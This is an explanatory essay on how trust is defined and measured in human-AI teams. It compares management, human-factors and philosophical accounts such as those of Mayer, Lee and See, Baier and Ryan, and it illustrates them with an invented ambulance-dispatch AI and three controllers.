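# Why trust is hard to define and apply in human-AI teams

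## What a human-AI team is and what trust has to do with it

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI agents that depend on each other's work and share a common goal. Here, an AI agent is software, sometimes inside a robot, that takes in information about a situation and acts or gives advice with some independence. In *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) add that each member has its own role, and they name healthcare and logistics among the industries where such collaboration is spreading. Researchers disagree about what counts as a team, and according to *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), many papers on human-AI teams don't make clear what "team" means.

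In a human team, nobody can watch everything the others do, so each member has to decide when to rely on a colleague and when to step in. Psychologists and management researchers have long treated trust as a large part of that decision. Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, applied the idea to automation, and researchers now apply it to AI agents. Much as with a human colleague, a team gains little from a capable agent if everyone ignores it, and can suffer serious damage if everyone obeys a poor one.

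Tielman and colleagues describe how disciplines differ in their interest in trust. Sociologists see trust as a way of coping with social complexity through shared norms, institutions and roles. Psychologists separate trust based on a judgement of competence from trust based on an emotional bond. Philosophers ask what must hold for trust to make sense, including which moral obligations come with it, and computer scientists want a variable they can model and adjust. Members of these disciplines met at three workshops in 2023 and 2024, where they sought a shared understanding of their differences rather than a single definition.

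### An invented case

In an invented example, an AI agent in an ambulance control room recommends which emergency call to serve first when several are waiting, and the controller on duty decides. The agent was right in 18 of its last 20 checked recommendations.

Three controllers work with the same AI agent. Ana says she trusts the agent but checks every recommendation. Ben says he does not trust it but follows it because he has no time to check. Carla follows it and has never asked herself whether she should. Ana's words suggest trust but her behavior suggests doubt, while the reverse is true of Ben. Carla's behavior also suggests trust, but she has formed no opinion about the agent.

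### Trust and the words near it

Researchers who disagree about trust still all describe a trustor, who trusts, and a trustee, the person or thing trusted. Most also accept two conditions that Tielman and colleagues set out. The trustor must be vulnerable, which means exposed to loss if the trustee fails, and must be uncertain what the trustee will do. Someone with perfect knowledge of the trustee could act on that knowledge and would not need trust. Trust also has a scope. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that a person may trust someone with one task but not another. For example, a controller might trust the agent to rank road accidents but not poisonings.

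Reliance means acting in a way that depends on something working as expected, regardless of how one feels about it. Ben relies on the agent every time he follows it. Most researchers treat trust as a state of mind and reliance as behavior, and a person can have either without the other. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, give the example of a seriously ill patient whose doctor proposes a treatment. The patient may trust the proposal but be unable to afford it, or may follow it without trusting it because there is no other option. Like Ben, many programmers use AI assistants even though they distrust their accuracy, as Baltes and colleagues note.

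In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people put scholarly questions to a large language model, a program that generates text, through two interfaces, one of which marked the evidence behind each claim. With that interface, participants reported moderately lower trust in the model, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly. The experiment could have missed a modest change in reliance because it had only 26 participants, but it shows why a fall in reported trust is a poor basis for predicting a fall in use.

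Trustworthiness consists of the qualities in a trustee that would make trust well placed. A careful, skilled doctor has them before any patient has met her. For an AI agent, they include accuracy, and many researchers and regulators would add security, privacy and fairness. Perceived trustworthiness is the trustor's belief about those qualities. This belief can be wrong, as when forged diplomas convince a patient that a doctor is skilled.

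Researchers disagree about how close that belief is to trust. Tielman and colleagues allow that trust can simply be the trustor's perception of how trustworthy the other is. Vereschak and colleagues distinguish the two because a patient can think highly of a doctor, which exposes her to no loss, and still decline to be treated by that doctor.

Vereschak and colleagues would speak of confidence rather than trust when little is at stake. A patient with a mild complaint shows confidence by taking a harmless pill without considering alternatives, sure that it can only help. If the same patient were gravely ill and the drug had serious side effects, following the doctor's advice would involve trust. In an experiment, a volunteer who sorts imaginary emergency calls for a flat fee loses nothing when the AI agent errs, so a high score on a trust questionnaire afterwards may reflect only confidence.

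Distrust is the expectation of harm or failure. A patient distrusts a doctor if he suspects that she recommends a drug to earn a commission, but he may have no view of a doctor he has just met. When Ben says that he does not trust the agent, he could mean that he distrusts it or that he has no view yet. Some researchers place distrust at the bottom of the same scale as trust. Vereschak and colleagues report a shift towards treating it as a separate state, so that one person can have a lot of both trust and distrust. For example, a controller might count on the agent's rankings while suspecting its supplier of hiding faults.

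### Too much trust and too little

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how well the system performs. The ambulance agent was right in 90 per cent of the checked cases. A controller who expects it to be right practically always over-trusts it, and one who expects it to be right half the time under-trusts it. Over-trust can lead to misuse, where people use a system for work it does not do well enough, and under-trust can lead to disuse, where they do not use a system that would have helped them.

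Suppose the agent is again right on 18 of the next 20 calls. A controller who follows every recommendation sends the ambulance to the wrong caller twice. One who rejects every recommendation avoids those two errors but loses 18 correct answers, and unless her own judgement is at least as good as the agent's, more callers wait who should not have waited. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. They adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. This requires more than calibration, because a controller may correctly believe that the agent errs one time in ten and still not know which recommendation to reject.

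In 2004, the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See added two refinements, which Baltes and colleagues explain. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. If a faulty update reduced the agent's correct answers from 18 in 20 to 12 in 20 and Carla went on exactly as before, her trust would have low resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular situation, such as night shifts or calls about children.

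A good match can also happen by luck. Carla might guess that the agent is right nine times in ten and match its record without ever having seen it. According to Baltes and colleagues, philosophers would call such trust well grounded but not justified. Trust based on a careful study of forged performance reports is the reverse, justified but not well grounded.

Calibration needs a measure of the system and a measure of the person, and both are hard to get. Twenty cases are too few to measure the system precisely, since 18 correct answers in 20 are compatible with a true success rate between about 70 and 97 per cent (a 95 per cent Wilson interval). Fairness and accountability are even harder to quantify. On the human side, Tielman and colleagues doubt whether it makes sense to compare a questionnaire score with a number for the system's trustworthiness. If Ana ticks six out of seven beside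 "I trust the agent", her six can't be ranked above or below 90 per cent. Ana's checks also take time that a caller may not have, and when they are worth that time remains an open question.

### How often researchers define trust

Many researchers who run experiments on trust in AI do not define trust. For their 2021 survey, Vereschak and colleagues collected 83 papers, the earliest from 2005, that reported experiments in which people made decisions with the help of an AI system. Only 22 of the papers defined trust, and between them they used 11 different definitions. All 11 described trust as an attitude, 8 included positive expectations, and only 3 mentioned vulnerability. But one of those 3 was Lee and See's, by far the most popular, and more than half of the 22 papers used a definition that included vulnerability. The lack of any definition in the other 61 papers is a bigger problem than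 the omission of vulnerability from some definitions.

That was the situation before chatbots came into general use. A newer review, *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025), covers 45 journal articles published before December 2023. Thirteen stated no clear definition of trust, and thirteen started from the 1995 account by the management researcher Roger Mayer and colleagues (one article appears in both groups). That account defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) extends the count to mid-2025 with 33 studies of how the design of an AI system affects trust in it.

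Other reviews cover single fields. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) covers medicine, *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) covers robots, and a review by Baltes and colleagues covers software engineering.

| Review | Papers reviewed | Papers with no definition of trust | Definitions in the others |
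| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vereschak and colleagues | 83 on AI-assisted decisions | 61 | 11 different definitions in 22 papers |
| Aquilino and colleagues | 45 with trust questionnaires | 13 | 13 articles start from Mayer and colleagues |
| Abramson and colleagues | 33 on the design of AI systems | 12 | 9 sources across 21 papers |
| Mertz and colleagues | 40 on AI in healthcare | 25 | No two papers share a definition |
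| de Souza and colleagues | 34 on robots | 10 | About 10 papers use a definition of their own |
| Baltes and colleagues | 58 on software engineering | 55 | 3 papers define trust, 1 uses an established model |

These numbers don't establish a trend, because the reviewers chose their papers by different rules. Aquilino and colleagues included only journal articles that used multi-item questionnaires, which probably favours authors with some training in psychology, while 79 of the 83 papers in the 2021 survey came from conferences. The software engineering papers only had to mention trust in the title or abstract, so a low figure there is less surprising. There is also some agreement on definitions. In the review by Abramson and colleagues, Lee and See's definition appeared six times and Mayer's four. Both definitions are older than the systems researchers now apply them to, and Mayer's came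 from the study of organisations, while Lee and See's came from the study of automation.

When researchers don't define trust, the word means whatever they measured. In 24 of the 33 studies that Abramson and colleagues examined, the only measure was self-report. By that measure, Ana trusts the ambulance agent, Ben does not, and Carla would have to decide when asked. Some software engineering researchers instead measure trust by how much AI-written code programmers accept. Baltes and colleagues criticise this practice because time pressure, the task and the possible consequences also affect what people accept. By that measure, Ben and Carla trust the agent completely, and Ana, who rejects the errors she catches, trusts it a little less. Two researchers studying the same control room could rank the same people in opposite orders, and both would report their results as findings about trust.

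### Who trusts the ambulance agent?

Whether Ana, Ben and Carla trust the AI agent depends on what trust is taken to be. If trust is an attitude towards any agent that may help, human or not, then Ana probably trusts the AI agent and Ben does not. Some philosophers reply that nobody in the room trusts it, because a trustee must have a will and be able to betray the trustor, so people can only rely on a machine. Others hold that a machine can be a proper object of trust without being a person, in which case Carla, who uses the agent without questioning it, may be the clearest case of the three. On another view, trust is several things, so Ana may trust the agent's competence without necessarily trusting its sincerity. Researchers who study team trust look for it in what the members of the control room have come to share, and would not expect to find it by asking Ana, Ben and Carla separately.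 Many computer scientists treat trust as a number that a program can compute, for example from a record of 18 correct recommendations in 20.

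## Trust as an attitude towards any agent that may help

Most human-factors researchers treat trust as an attitude that a person can hold towards a machine as well as a colleague. They took much of this idea from management research, above all from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). The paper aimed to explain why one person at work trusts another, at a time when American companies were setting up self-directed teams whose members a supervisor could no longer watch directly.

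### Trust between people at work

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because the trustor expects that party to do something that matters to the trustor. This willingness must not depend on whether the trustor can monitor or control the other party. A supervisor acts on this willingness when she lets an employee handle an important account, since she will face the consequences if the employee handles it badly.

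This willingness depends partly on how the trustor sees the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a particular domain, so a manager may trust an analyst to work with figures but not to deal with a customer. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the trustor for reasons other than profit, as a mentor may want to help a protégé without reward. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Someone who always puts profit above everything else is consistent, but has integrity only to a trustor who approves of that principle.

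An employee considering whether to admit a mistake to her manager has reason to look for ability, benevolence and integrity. A capable and honest manager who feels no attachment to her might use the information to benefit the company at her expense. A kind but inept one might tell the wrong people. Employees also differ in how readily they trust anyone. Mayer and colleagues call this propensity to trust, and Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir later made it one layer of a three-layer model.

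Trust also requires more than predictability. An employee may keep quiet precisely because he knows that his boss punishes whoever brings bad news. Not every risk involves trust, either. A farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain, but Mayer and colleagues deny that he trusts the rain, because he is not making himself vulnerable to another party. They limit their definition to trust in an identifiable party whom the trustor perceives as acting "with volition", or by its own will. Under this definition, an operator who sees no will in an automatic pump cannot trust it, just as the farmer cannot trust the rain.

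### From colleagues to automatic controllers

The human-factors researcher Bonnie Muir had already begun to apply theories of trust between people to machines. In papers from 1987 and 1994, she considered how the operators of industrial plants come to trust automatic controllers. Her model drew on the sociologist Bernard Barber, who had described what people expect when they trust, including competence and a duty to put others' interests first. It also drew on John Rempel and colleagues, who studied close relationships and had argued that trust begins with predictability, moves on to dependability and ends in faith. Muir likewise expected operators to first learn to predict a controller, then come to see it as dependable, and only later have a general faith in it.

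In *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process control simulation* (1996), Muir and Moray tested this model in two experiments with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. The operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even one that made no difference to the plant's overall performance. The stages of trust came in the opposite order to the one the model predicted, with faith first and predictability last.

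Later experiments supported neither Muir's order nor the reverse. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the pasteurisation task with 12 male students and then with engineering students, and tested the model in a driving simulator. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. Long, Lee and colleagues, in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, ran two experiments with a reprogrammed plant and found no support for either order. The samples were small and the research teams overlapped, but the stages still look like the weakest part of what Muir borrowed.

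By 2004, Lee and See had already dropped the idea that trust develops in fixed stages. *Trust in automation* argued that people build trust from whatever information they have, so an operator who reads about a controller's purpose before using it may well start with faith. This would explain the 1996 result, but it would also explain almost any other order unless the experimenter records what information each operator had and when.

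Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An agent is a person or an automated system that acts on the world on someone's behalf, and it does not need a will. They wanted this definition for practical reasons. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice that the navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

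### What became of ability, benevolence and integrity

Lee and See kept the idea that trust depends on how the trustor sees the trustee, but they changed the relevant qualities to performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and has done. Process is how it works, and in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

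| Quality of a person, in Mayer and colleagues | Quality of automation, in Lee and See | What they kept | What they replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | Performance | Trust concerns a particular task | Very little |
| Integrity | Process | The trustor looks beyond single actions to lasting characteristics | Suitable algorithms take the place of acceptable principles |
| Benevolence | Purpose | The trustor expects support for her goals | The designer's intention takes the place of goodwill towards the trustor |

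Ability is the easiest quality to carry over from people to artificial agents. Ana can judge the ambulance agent's ability as she would a new colleague's, for example by asking how often it is right about road accidents. Integrity is harder to carry over, because people show it most clearly by keeping to a principle when they would gain by breaking it. A pump controller has nothing to gain by breaking a principle, so its integrity can only mean that it is consistent and suited to the task.

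Benevolence changes most when the trusted agent is a machine. Lee and See acknowledge that automation has no intentions, and that loyalty, benevolence and shared values are the most fundamental elements of trust between people, but they argue that a system embodies its designers' intentions. However, the designer of the ambulance agent has never met Ana. He may have wanted to shorten average waiting times or to win a contract, and neither intention is a personal attachment to her.

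The two lists also match less closely than they appear to in the table. In their text, Lee and See count predictability as part of performance, but they place one author's "predictability" under process when they sort the qualities named in older studies. They offer the three headings as a concise way to organise what people know about a system, and a few doubtful cases matter little for that purpose.

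The table omits another loss. Two colleagues each know that the other is judging them, and one may behave well to win the other's trust, but this doesn't happen between an operator and a pump. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, in *The dynamics of trust comparing humans to automation* (2000), tested whether this difference matters. Operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases.

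Trust affected delegation in the same way in both conditions, but less strongly when operators believed that their partner was human. Operators who thought they themselves appeared untrustworthy were also more likely to hand over the pump to a supposed human partner, but not to the automatic controller. One definition of trust can therefore cover both kinds of partner, but researchers can't assume that equal trust will lead to equal delegation.

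### From belief to action

Before 2004, different researchers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness or a behavior. Lee and See organized these definitions using a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about something give rise to an attitude, which is an evaluation that includes feeling. The attitude shapes an intention, which leads to behavior if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this chain, and reliance is the behavior.

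Suppose a controller learns that the ambulance agent was right in 18 of 20 checked cases, which gives her a belief about the agent. She comes to feel that she can count on it, which is an attitude, and she forms the intention to follow it for the rest of her shift. Then the screen freezes and she has to rank the calls herself. She has stopped relying on the agent, but her trust in it need not have changed.

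Workload, perceived risk, the effort of using the system and the person's confidence in her own ability also affect the intention. Lee and See describe a study of a navigation aid that sometimes gave wrong information. Its errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one. A researcher who defined trust as use of the system could not separate the drivers' opinion of the aid from their confidence in finding their own way.

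What people do also affects what they later believe. An operator who never uses an automatic pump can't see how well it works, so her trust has little chance to grow. A colleague who started with slightly more trust may try the pump, find that it works and come to trust it much more. A small initial difference in trust can therefore lead one operator to work almost entirely by hand and the other to use the automation almost all the time.

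### The case for a neutral definition

Lee and See do not restrict what can be a trustee, so researchers can use one definition for a colleague, a pump and an AI agent, and test experimentally where people's responses differ. Lewandowsky and colleagues could not have compared trust in the two partners if they had defined trust as something that only people can receive.

Researchers can also test the theory. In a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray, which Lee and See summarise, participants rated their trust in a pasteurisation plant on separate scales for its performance, process and purpose. Changes in how well the plant worked most affected the performance ratings, while the presence of a fault most affected the process ratings. The results could have been different, and Muir's stages show that part of the theory can fail. In later work, Lee and Moray modelled trust as adjusting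 gradually after a fault, which has its largest effect immediately and then a smaller effect that fades exponentially. Their equation accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in how operators relied on the automation.

The theory also helps designers. Lee and See advise them to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They recommend showing the system's past performance in different situations, revealing intermediate results in a form operators can understand, and explaining what the system is for. The developers of the ambulance agent could display its success rate separately for road accidents and poisonings, list the symptoms behind each recommendation, and warn controllers that the agent is meant for calls about adults. Controllers would then have reasons to follow the agent in some cases and not in others.

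This advice can conflict with the goal of using the most accurate system. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice if operators can understand it well enough to know when to rely on it. They do not say how often this is true, or how far training and better displays could remove the need to choose between capability and ease of understanding.

### Whether an attitude differs from a willingness

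Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) argue in *Trust Us* that the two definitions differ, although many researchers cite them as if they were the same. They classify trust as Lee and See define it as an attitude, and trust as Mayer and colleagues define it as an intention. For example, a driver may say she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour but still stay on her usual road. To avoid confusion, they call the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and reserve "trust" for the intention. In their model, a person compares what she expects with the system's help to what she expects without it, and then either trusts the system or does not.

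This makes experiments easier to compare, but it changes where trust comes in the 1995 model. Mayer and colleagues themselves call willingness an attitude and point out that holding it involves no risk. In their model, the trustor already has some level of trust, compares it with the risk she perceives, and acts if the trust is greater. Wisniewski and colleagues introduce risk one step earlier, before trust exists.

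The change would matter if, on the night of a train crash, a controller who normally follows the agent decided to rank the calls from the crash herself. According to Mayer and colleagues, she may trust the agent as much as on any other night but see a greater risk in following it. Lee and See would also allow that her trust is unchanged, since they list perceived risk as a separate influence on intention. Wisniewski and colleagues, whose model joins these two older definitions, would conclude that she does not trust the agent with these calls.

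The two definitions differ more over vulnerability. Lee and See (2004) treat it as a feature of the situation, so the trustor may be exposed to loss without having thought about it. Mayer and colleagues (1995) require the trustor to recognise the risk and be willing to accept it. A person who thinks well of an agent but has never considered what would happen if it failed can therefore meet Lee and See's definition without meeting Mayer and colleagues'.

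### Agents that set their own subgoals

Lee and See wrote about automation that did not, in their words, show "truly autonomous behavior". To keep their discussion simple, they treated reliance as switching the system on or off. Many AI agents now divide a task into steps that nobody specified, and it is less clear what it means for such an agent to help someone achieve her goals.

Suppose a new version of the ambulance agent sends out vehicles itself, and its developers have given it the goal of reducing the average wait across the city. It keeps two ambulances near a stadium in case of an emergency there, so a caller with a broken wrist waits an extra hour. The agent has helped the controller if her goal is a short average wait, but hindered her if she wants to help this caller. To judge whether the agent will help her, she needs to know whether it weighs one caller against another as she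 would. Knowing the developers' purpose isn't enough, because they chose the overall goal but not the decision to hold back two ambulances.

*Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that Lee and See's definition mainly reflects relationships in which a human clearly supervises a machine. Modern AI systems interact with people more like human teammates do, so researchers should think of trust as something that changes within a relationship.

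The objection is stronger against the three qualities than against the definition. Human employees also set their own subgoals, and managers still trust them to help. The definition's phrase "help achieve goals" can cover the new ambulance agent if the controller is clear about which goals she means. But the designer's purpose is no longer a good substitute for benevolence and shared values when the agent makes choices the designer did not foresee.

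The older account may even suit such an agent better. Mayer and colleagues require only that the trustor perceive the other party as having volition, and a controller who watches an agent make and revise its own plans may well perceive it that way. She might then judge its integrity, as they define it, by asking whether it keeps to principles she accepts.

### How researchers use the borrowed theory

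*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,156 articles that measured people's trust in AI. About 26 per cent cited Lee and See, more than any other work, and about 15 per cent cited Mayer and colleagues.

Far fewer use a theory of trust. Benk and colleagues read 128 of the most cited articles closely and found that 56 applied no theoretical model of trust in AI. Another 38 added trust in a system to an existing theory, often one about why people adopt new technology. Only six tested hypotheses drawn from a theory of trust. One of the six started from Lee and See's idea of calibration, but its discussion of the results did not explicitly return to their theory. In 88 of the 128 articles, researchers measured trust only once, although both theories describe it as changing with experience.

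These figures reflect AI research more than human-factors research. Benk and colleagues excluded conventional automation, the technology Lee and See had in mind, and only 34 of the 1,156 articles came from human factors and ergonomics. The 128 articles were also among the most cited in their fields, so they may not be typical, but other researchers are most likely to copy them. Benk and colleagues consider it an open question how far the older theories apply to the wide range of current AI systems.

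Other researchers have tried to repair the theory or have questioned parts of it, but they still use it. Abramson and colleagues reviewed studies up to mid-2025 and found that the 2004 definition was still the most common. Wisniewski and colleagues offered their joint model so that different laboratories could measure the same things. Nguyen and colleagues cite recent meta-analyses (which pool the results of many experiments) that cast doubt on the assumed link between an attitude of trust and actual reliance.

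Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance but does not determine it, so a weak link between the two would not refute their theory. But if researchers explained every mismatch afterwards by workload or self-confidence, no result could count against the theory. They can avoid this by measuring those influences during the experiment and predicting in advance when people who trust a system will not use it.

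### What the account implies for Ana, Ben and Carla

By the 2004 definition, Ana trusts the agent if she expects it to help her, even though she checks every recommendation. She may check because a mistake could kill someone, or because her employer requires it. Mayer and colleagues would be less sure that she trusts it, since they treat monitoring as a sign that a person is not taking a risk. But they define trust as a willingness that does not depend on being able to monitor, and Ana has that willingness if she would still follow the agent when she could not check it.

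Ben relies on the agent without trusting it. Mayer and colleagues note that people may cooperate without trust when they have no alternative, and Lee and See would cite his workload as a reason. Separating attitude from behavior is most useful in a case like his, because a supervisor who saw only how often he follows the agent would think he was its strongest supporter.

The two accounts may differ on whether Carla trusts the agent. Mayer and colleagues, like the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, distinguish trust from confidence by whether the person has considered an alternative. Carla has never considered doing anything other than following the agent, so by this standard she does not trust it. Lee and See allow that people can respond to an agent through habit and feeling without being aware of doing so, so Carla may have an attitude that she has never put into words. If the agent's next mistake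 surprised her rather than leaving her indifferent, that would be some evidence that she had expected it to help and was not following it only out of routine.

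## The view that machines can be relied on but not trusted

Lee and See's definition allows a person to trust a pump as well as a colleague, and many philosophers think this is too broad. They agree that people rely on machines, often with good reason, but they think a person can trust only someone who could betray her. On their view, a controller who says she trusts the ambulance agent either means she relies on it or is mistaken about what kind of thing it is.

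### Disappointment and betrayal

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier asked how trusting other people differs from merely relying on them. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they were counting on his habits and not on his goodwill.

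Baier also imagines a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may still rely on the shop because they have no other, on new security guards to frighten poisoners away, and on the owner to take precautions to protect his profits. They trust the owner only if they also expect him to want his customers to be safe. As a first approximation, Baier describes trust as accepting that another person could show ill will, or a lack of goodwill, without expecting it.

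Many philosophers use the contrast between disappointment and betrayal to test for trust. If a failure could only disappoint the person who relied on something, she was not trusting it. Suppose the ambulance agent ranks a heart attack below a sprained ankle. Ana may be horrified, but by this test the agent has not betrayed her. A colleague who did the same thing to finish his shift early would have betrayed her.

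Baier also observed that a trustee usually has some discretion over how to look after what the trustor cares about, which matters for AI agents. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple goes beyond what the parents entrusted to her, even if she means well. Discretion also lets a trustee disguise harm as an honest judgement that turned out badly, and Baier regards exposure to such hidden harm as the special vulnerability that comes with trust.

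### What trust adds to reliance

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes a long disagreement about what that factor is. Baier proposed goodwill. In 1996, Karen Jones added that the trustor expects the trustee to respond favourably to the thought that the trustor is counting on her. This expectation explains why trust can be unwelcome. A woman may be glad that an acquaintance thinks she is kind, but object when he starts counting on her.

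Richard Holton argued in 1994 that relying on someone's goodwill is not enough for trust, because a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. He proposed that to trust is to rely on someone from the "participant stance", the attitude people take towards those they hold answerable for what they do. Someone who takes this stance is ready to feel betrayed if the other person fails her and grateful if he does not. Holton contrasted this with relying on a machine, whose failure he wrote merely disappoints us, in a passage quoted in *Trust in Technological Systems* (Nickel, 2011).

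Katherine Hawley rejected accounts of trust based on motives and proposed one based on commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a worker who is bad at judging quantities and always brings too much lunch. A colleague who eats the leftovers relies on him but does not trust him, because he never committed to feeding her. If they had planned to share lunch and he brought none, she could reasonably feel betrayed.

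On Hawley's account, trusting someone to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet it. Distrusting her means believing she has the commitment but not relying on her to meet it. Neither attitude is appropriate where there is no commitment. For example, two armed strangers who meet in a lawless desert may try to predict whether the other will shoot, but neither has promised anything, so one who shoots shows many vices but not untrustworthiness.

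*Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* raises a problem for these definitions. Two good friends, Alice and Alistair, each offer to water Ethel's plants while she is on holiday. Ethel turns Alice down because Alistair needs a reason to get out of the house. She knows of Alice's promise and does not rely on it, so Hawley's definition implies that she distrusts Alice, which is clearly wrong. The paper repairs the definition by adding that distrust involves doubts about whether the person would keep the commitment. The repaired definition still requires a commitment, so it gives no new reason to think that machines can be trusted.

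| Philosopher | What trust adds to reliance | What the ambulance agent would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baier | Goodwill towards the trustor | To care about Ana or about what she cares about |
| Jones, in 1996 | Goodwill and a favourable response to being counted on | To be moved by the fact that Ana is counting on it |
| Holton | A readiness to feel betrayed or grateful | To be a fitting target for those feelings |
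| Hawley | A commitment by the trustee | To have undertaken to rank the calls properly |

Requiring goodwill excludes machines most clearly, but it is the weakest of these answers. People trust strangers without assuming that the strangers feel friendly towards them. Jones first avoided this problem by counting conscientiousness as goodwill, but she later worried that such a broad notion was "a meaningless catchall" and gave up her account. Commitment and answerability therefore give philosophers better arguments for excluding machines.

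### Ryan's case against "trustworthy AI"

In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission called for trustworthy AI and included the technology itself among the things that should be trustworthy. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) replied that AI is not the kind of thing anyone can trust.

1. Philosophers offer three main accounts of trust, which Ryan calls affective, normative and rational.
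2. Affective trust requires a trustee who acts out of goodwill and is moved by the trust placed in her.
3. AI has no feelings, so nobody's trust can move it.
4. Normative trust requires a trustee who can bear responsibility for doing what she ought to do.
5. AI cannot bear moral responsibility for its actions.
6. Rational trust requires only a prediction that the trustee will perform, whatever the motive, so AI qualifies.
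7. Acting on such a prediction is reliance and not trust.
8. People can therefore rely on AI but cannot trust it.

All three accounts require the trustor to have confidence in the trustee, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to its actions. Ryan accepts that AI can meet these conditions. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car may be confident that it will arrive, may be right that it is competent and is vulnerable if it crashes. The accounts differ on whether trust also has conditions about betrayal or motive, and AI fails only those conditions.

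The argument depends heavily on the seventh step, because without it AI would satisfy one of the three accounts of trust. Ryan supports the step with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him properly, but only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behavior and rely on it, yet it would be odd to say that they trust him. Ryan also borrows Onora O'Neill's point that two competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but may still differ over whether to trust him.

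The employer is a good example of reliance without trust, but he is a person with bad motives. A pump has no motives, so the example doesn't show that predicting a pump's behavior falls short of trust for the same reason. Some philosophers also reject the seventh step. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Faulkner separates predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief that the other will perform, from affective trust, which includes the expectation that the other ought to perform. Only affective trust can be betrayed, but Faulkner counts both as trust. If he is right, Ryan has shown only that people cannot place affective trust in AI.

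### Ryan's practical worries

Ryan fears that talk of trusting AI encourages people to attribute human qualities to it, and so gives them a false idea of what it can do. He also fears that such talk moves responsibility away from the people who build and use AI. If a highly automated car crashed because of a fault in its decision-making system, the manufacturer might try to blame the car's autonomy.

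Some philosophers have argued that it would be unfair to blame developers for the actions of a system that learns and that nobody fully controls. Ryan replies that companies are already responsible for harm caused by their products, and that it would be a good thing if liability made developers more cautious. He would drop the phrase "trustworthy AI" or replace it with "reliable AI".

This is a good argument for keeping developers responsible but a weak one for the claim that AI cannot be a trustee. Patients trust surgeons even though a hospital may have to pay for a surgeon's mistake. It is also unclear how much calling AI "trustworthy" affects who takes responsibility for it. By Ryan's own account, makers of self-driving cars were already accepting responsibility for them when talk of trustworthy AI was common. A company that advertises its product as trustworthy may even find it harder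 to disclaim responsibility for a failure.

Ryan wants people to place their trust in organisations and the individuals in them. A buyer on eBay relies on the website to work and on its algorithms to suggest products, but trusts the company to deal with fraud. This fits Baier's view that people can trust firms and nations. It fits Hawley's view less well because, according to *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023), she doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups at all. Anyone who uses Hawley's account to argue that the ambulance agent cannot be trusted therefore needs a further reason to say that its supplier can be.

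Nickel adds that people can't always transfer their trust to a machine's makers. When a driver turns the key, she relies on the ignition to fire, and no employee of the car company does that for her. Similarly, Ana may trust the supplier to have tested the ambulance agent, but she depends on a ranking that nobody at the supplier has seen.

### Friends and services

The security specialist Bruce Schneier shares Ryan's worry about responsibility but still uses the word "trust". His *AI and Trust* (2025) distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on morals and reputation, from social trust, which rests mainly on laws and security technology. Someone who asks a friend to take a package across town trusts the friend as a person. If she takes it to the post office instead, she only needs to believe that the service is reliable and predictable. Uber passengers get into a stranger's car because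 driver and passenger are both under surveillance and want good ratings.

People use the word "trust" for both friends and services, and Schneier thinks this leads them to make the category error of treating companies as friends when they are services. He expects people to make the same error with AI, and to more harmful effect, because an AI assistant converses in ordinary language and may know a great deal about its user. A user who thinks of a chatbot as a friend is less likely to ask whether it recommended a hotel because it is the best deal or because the chatbot's developer earns a commission.

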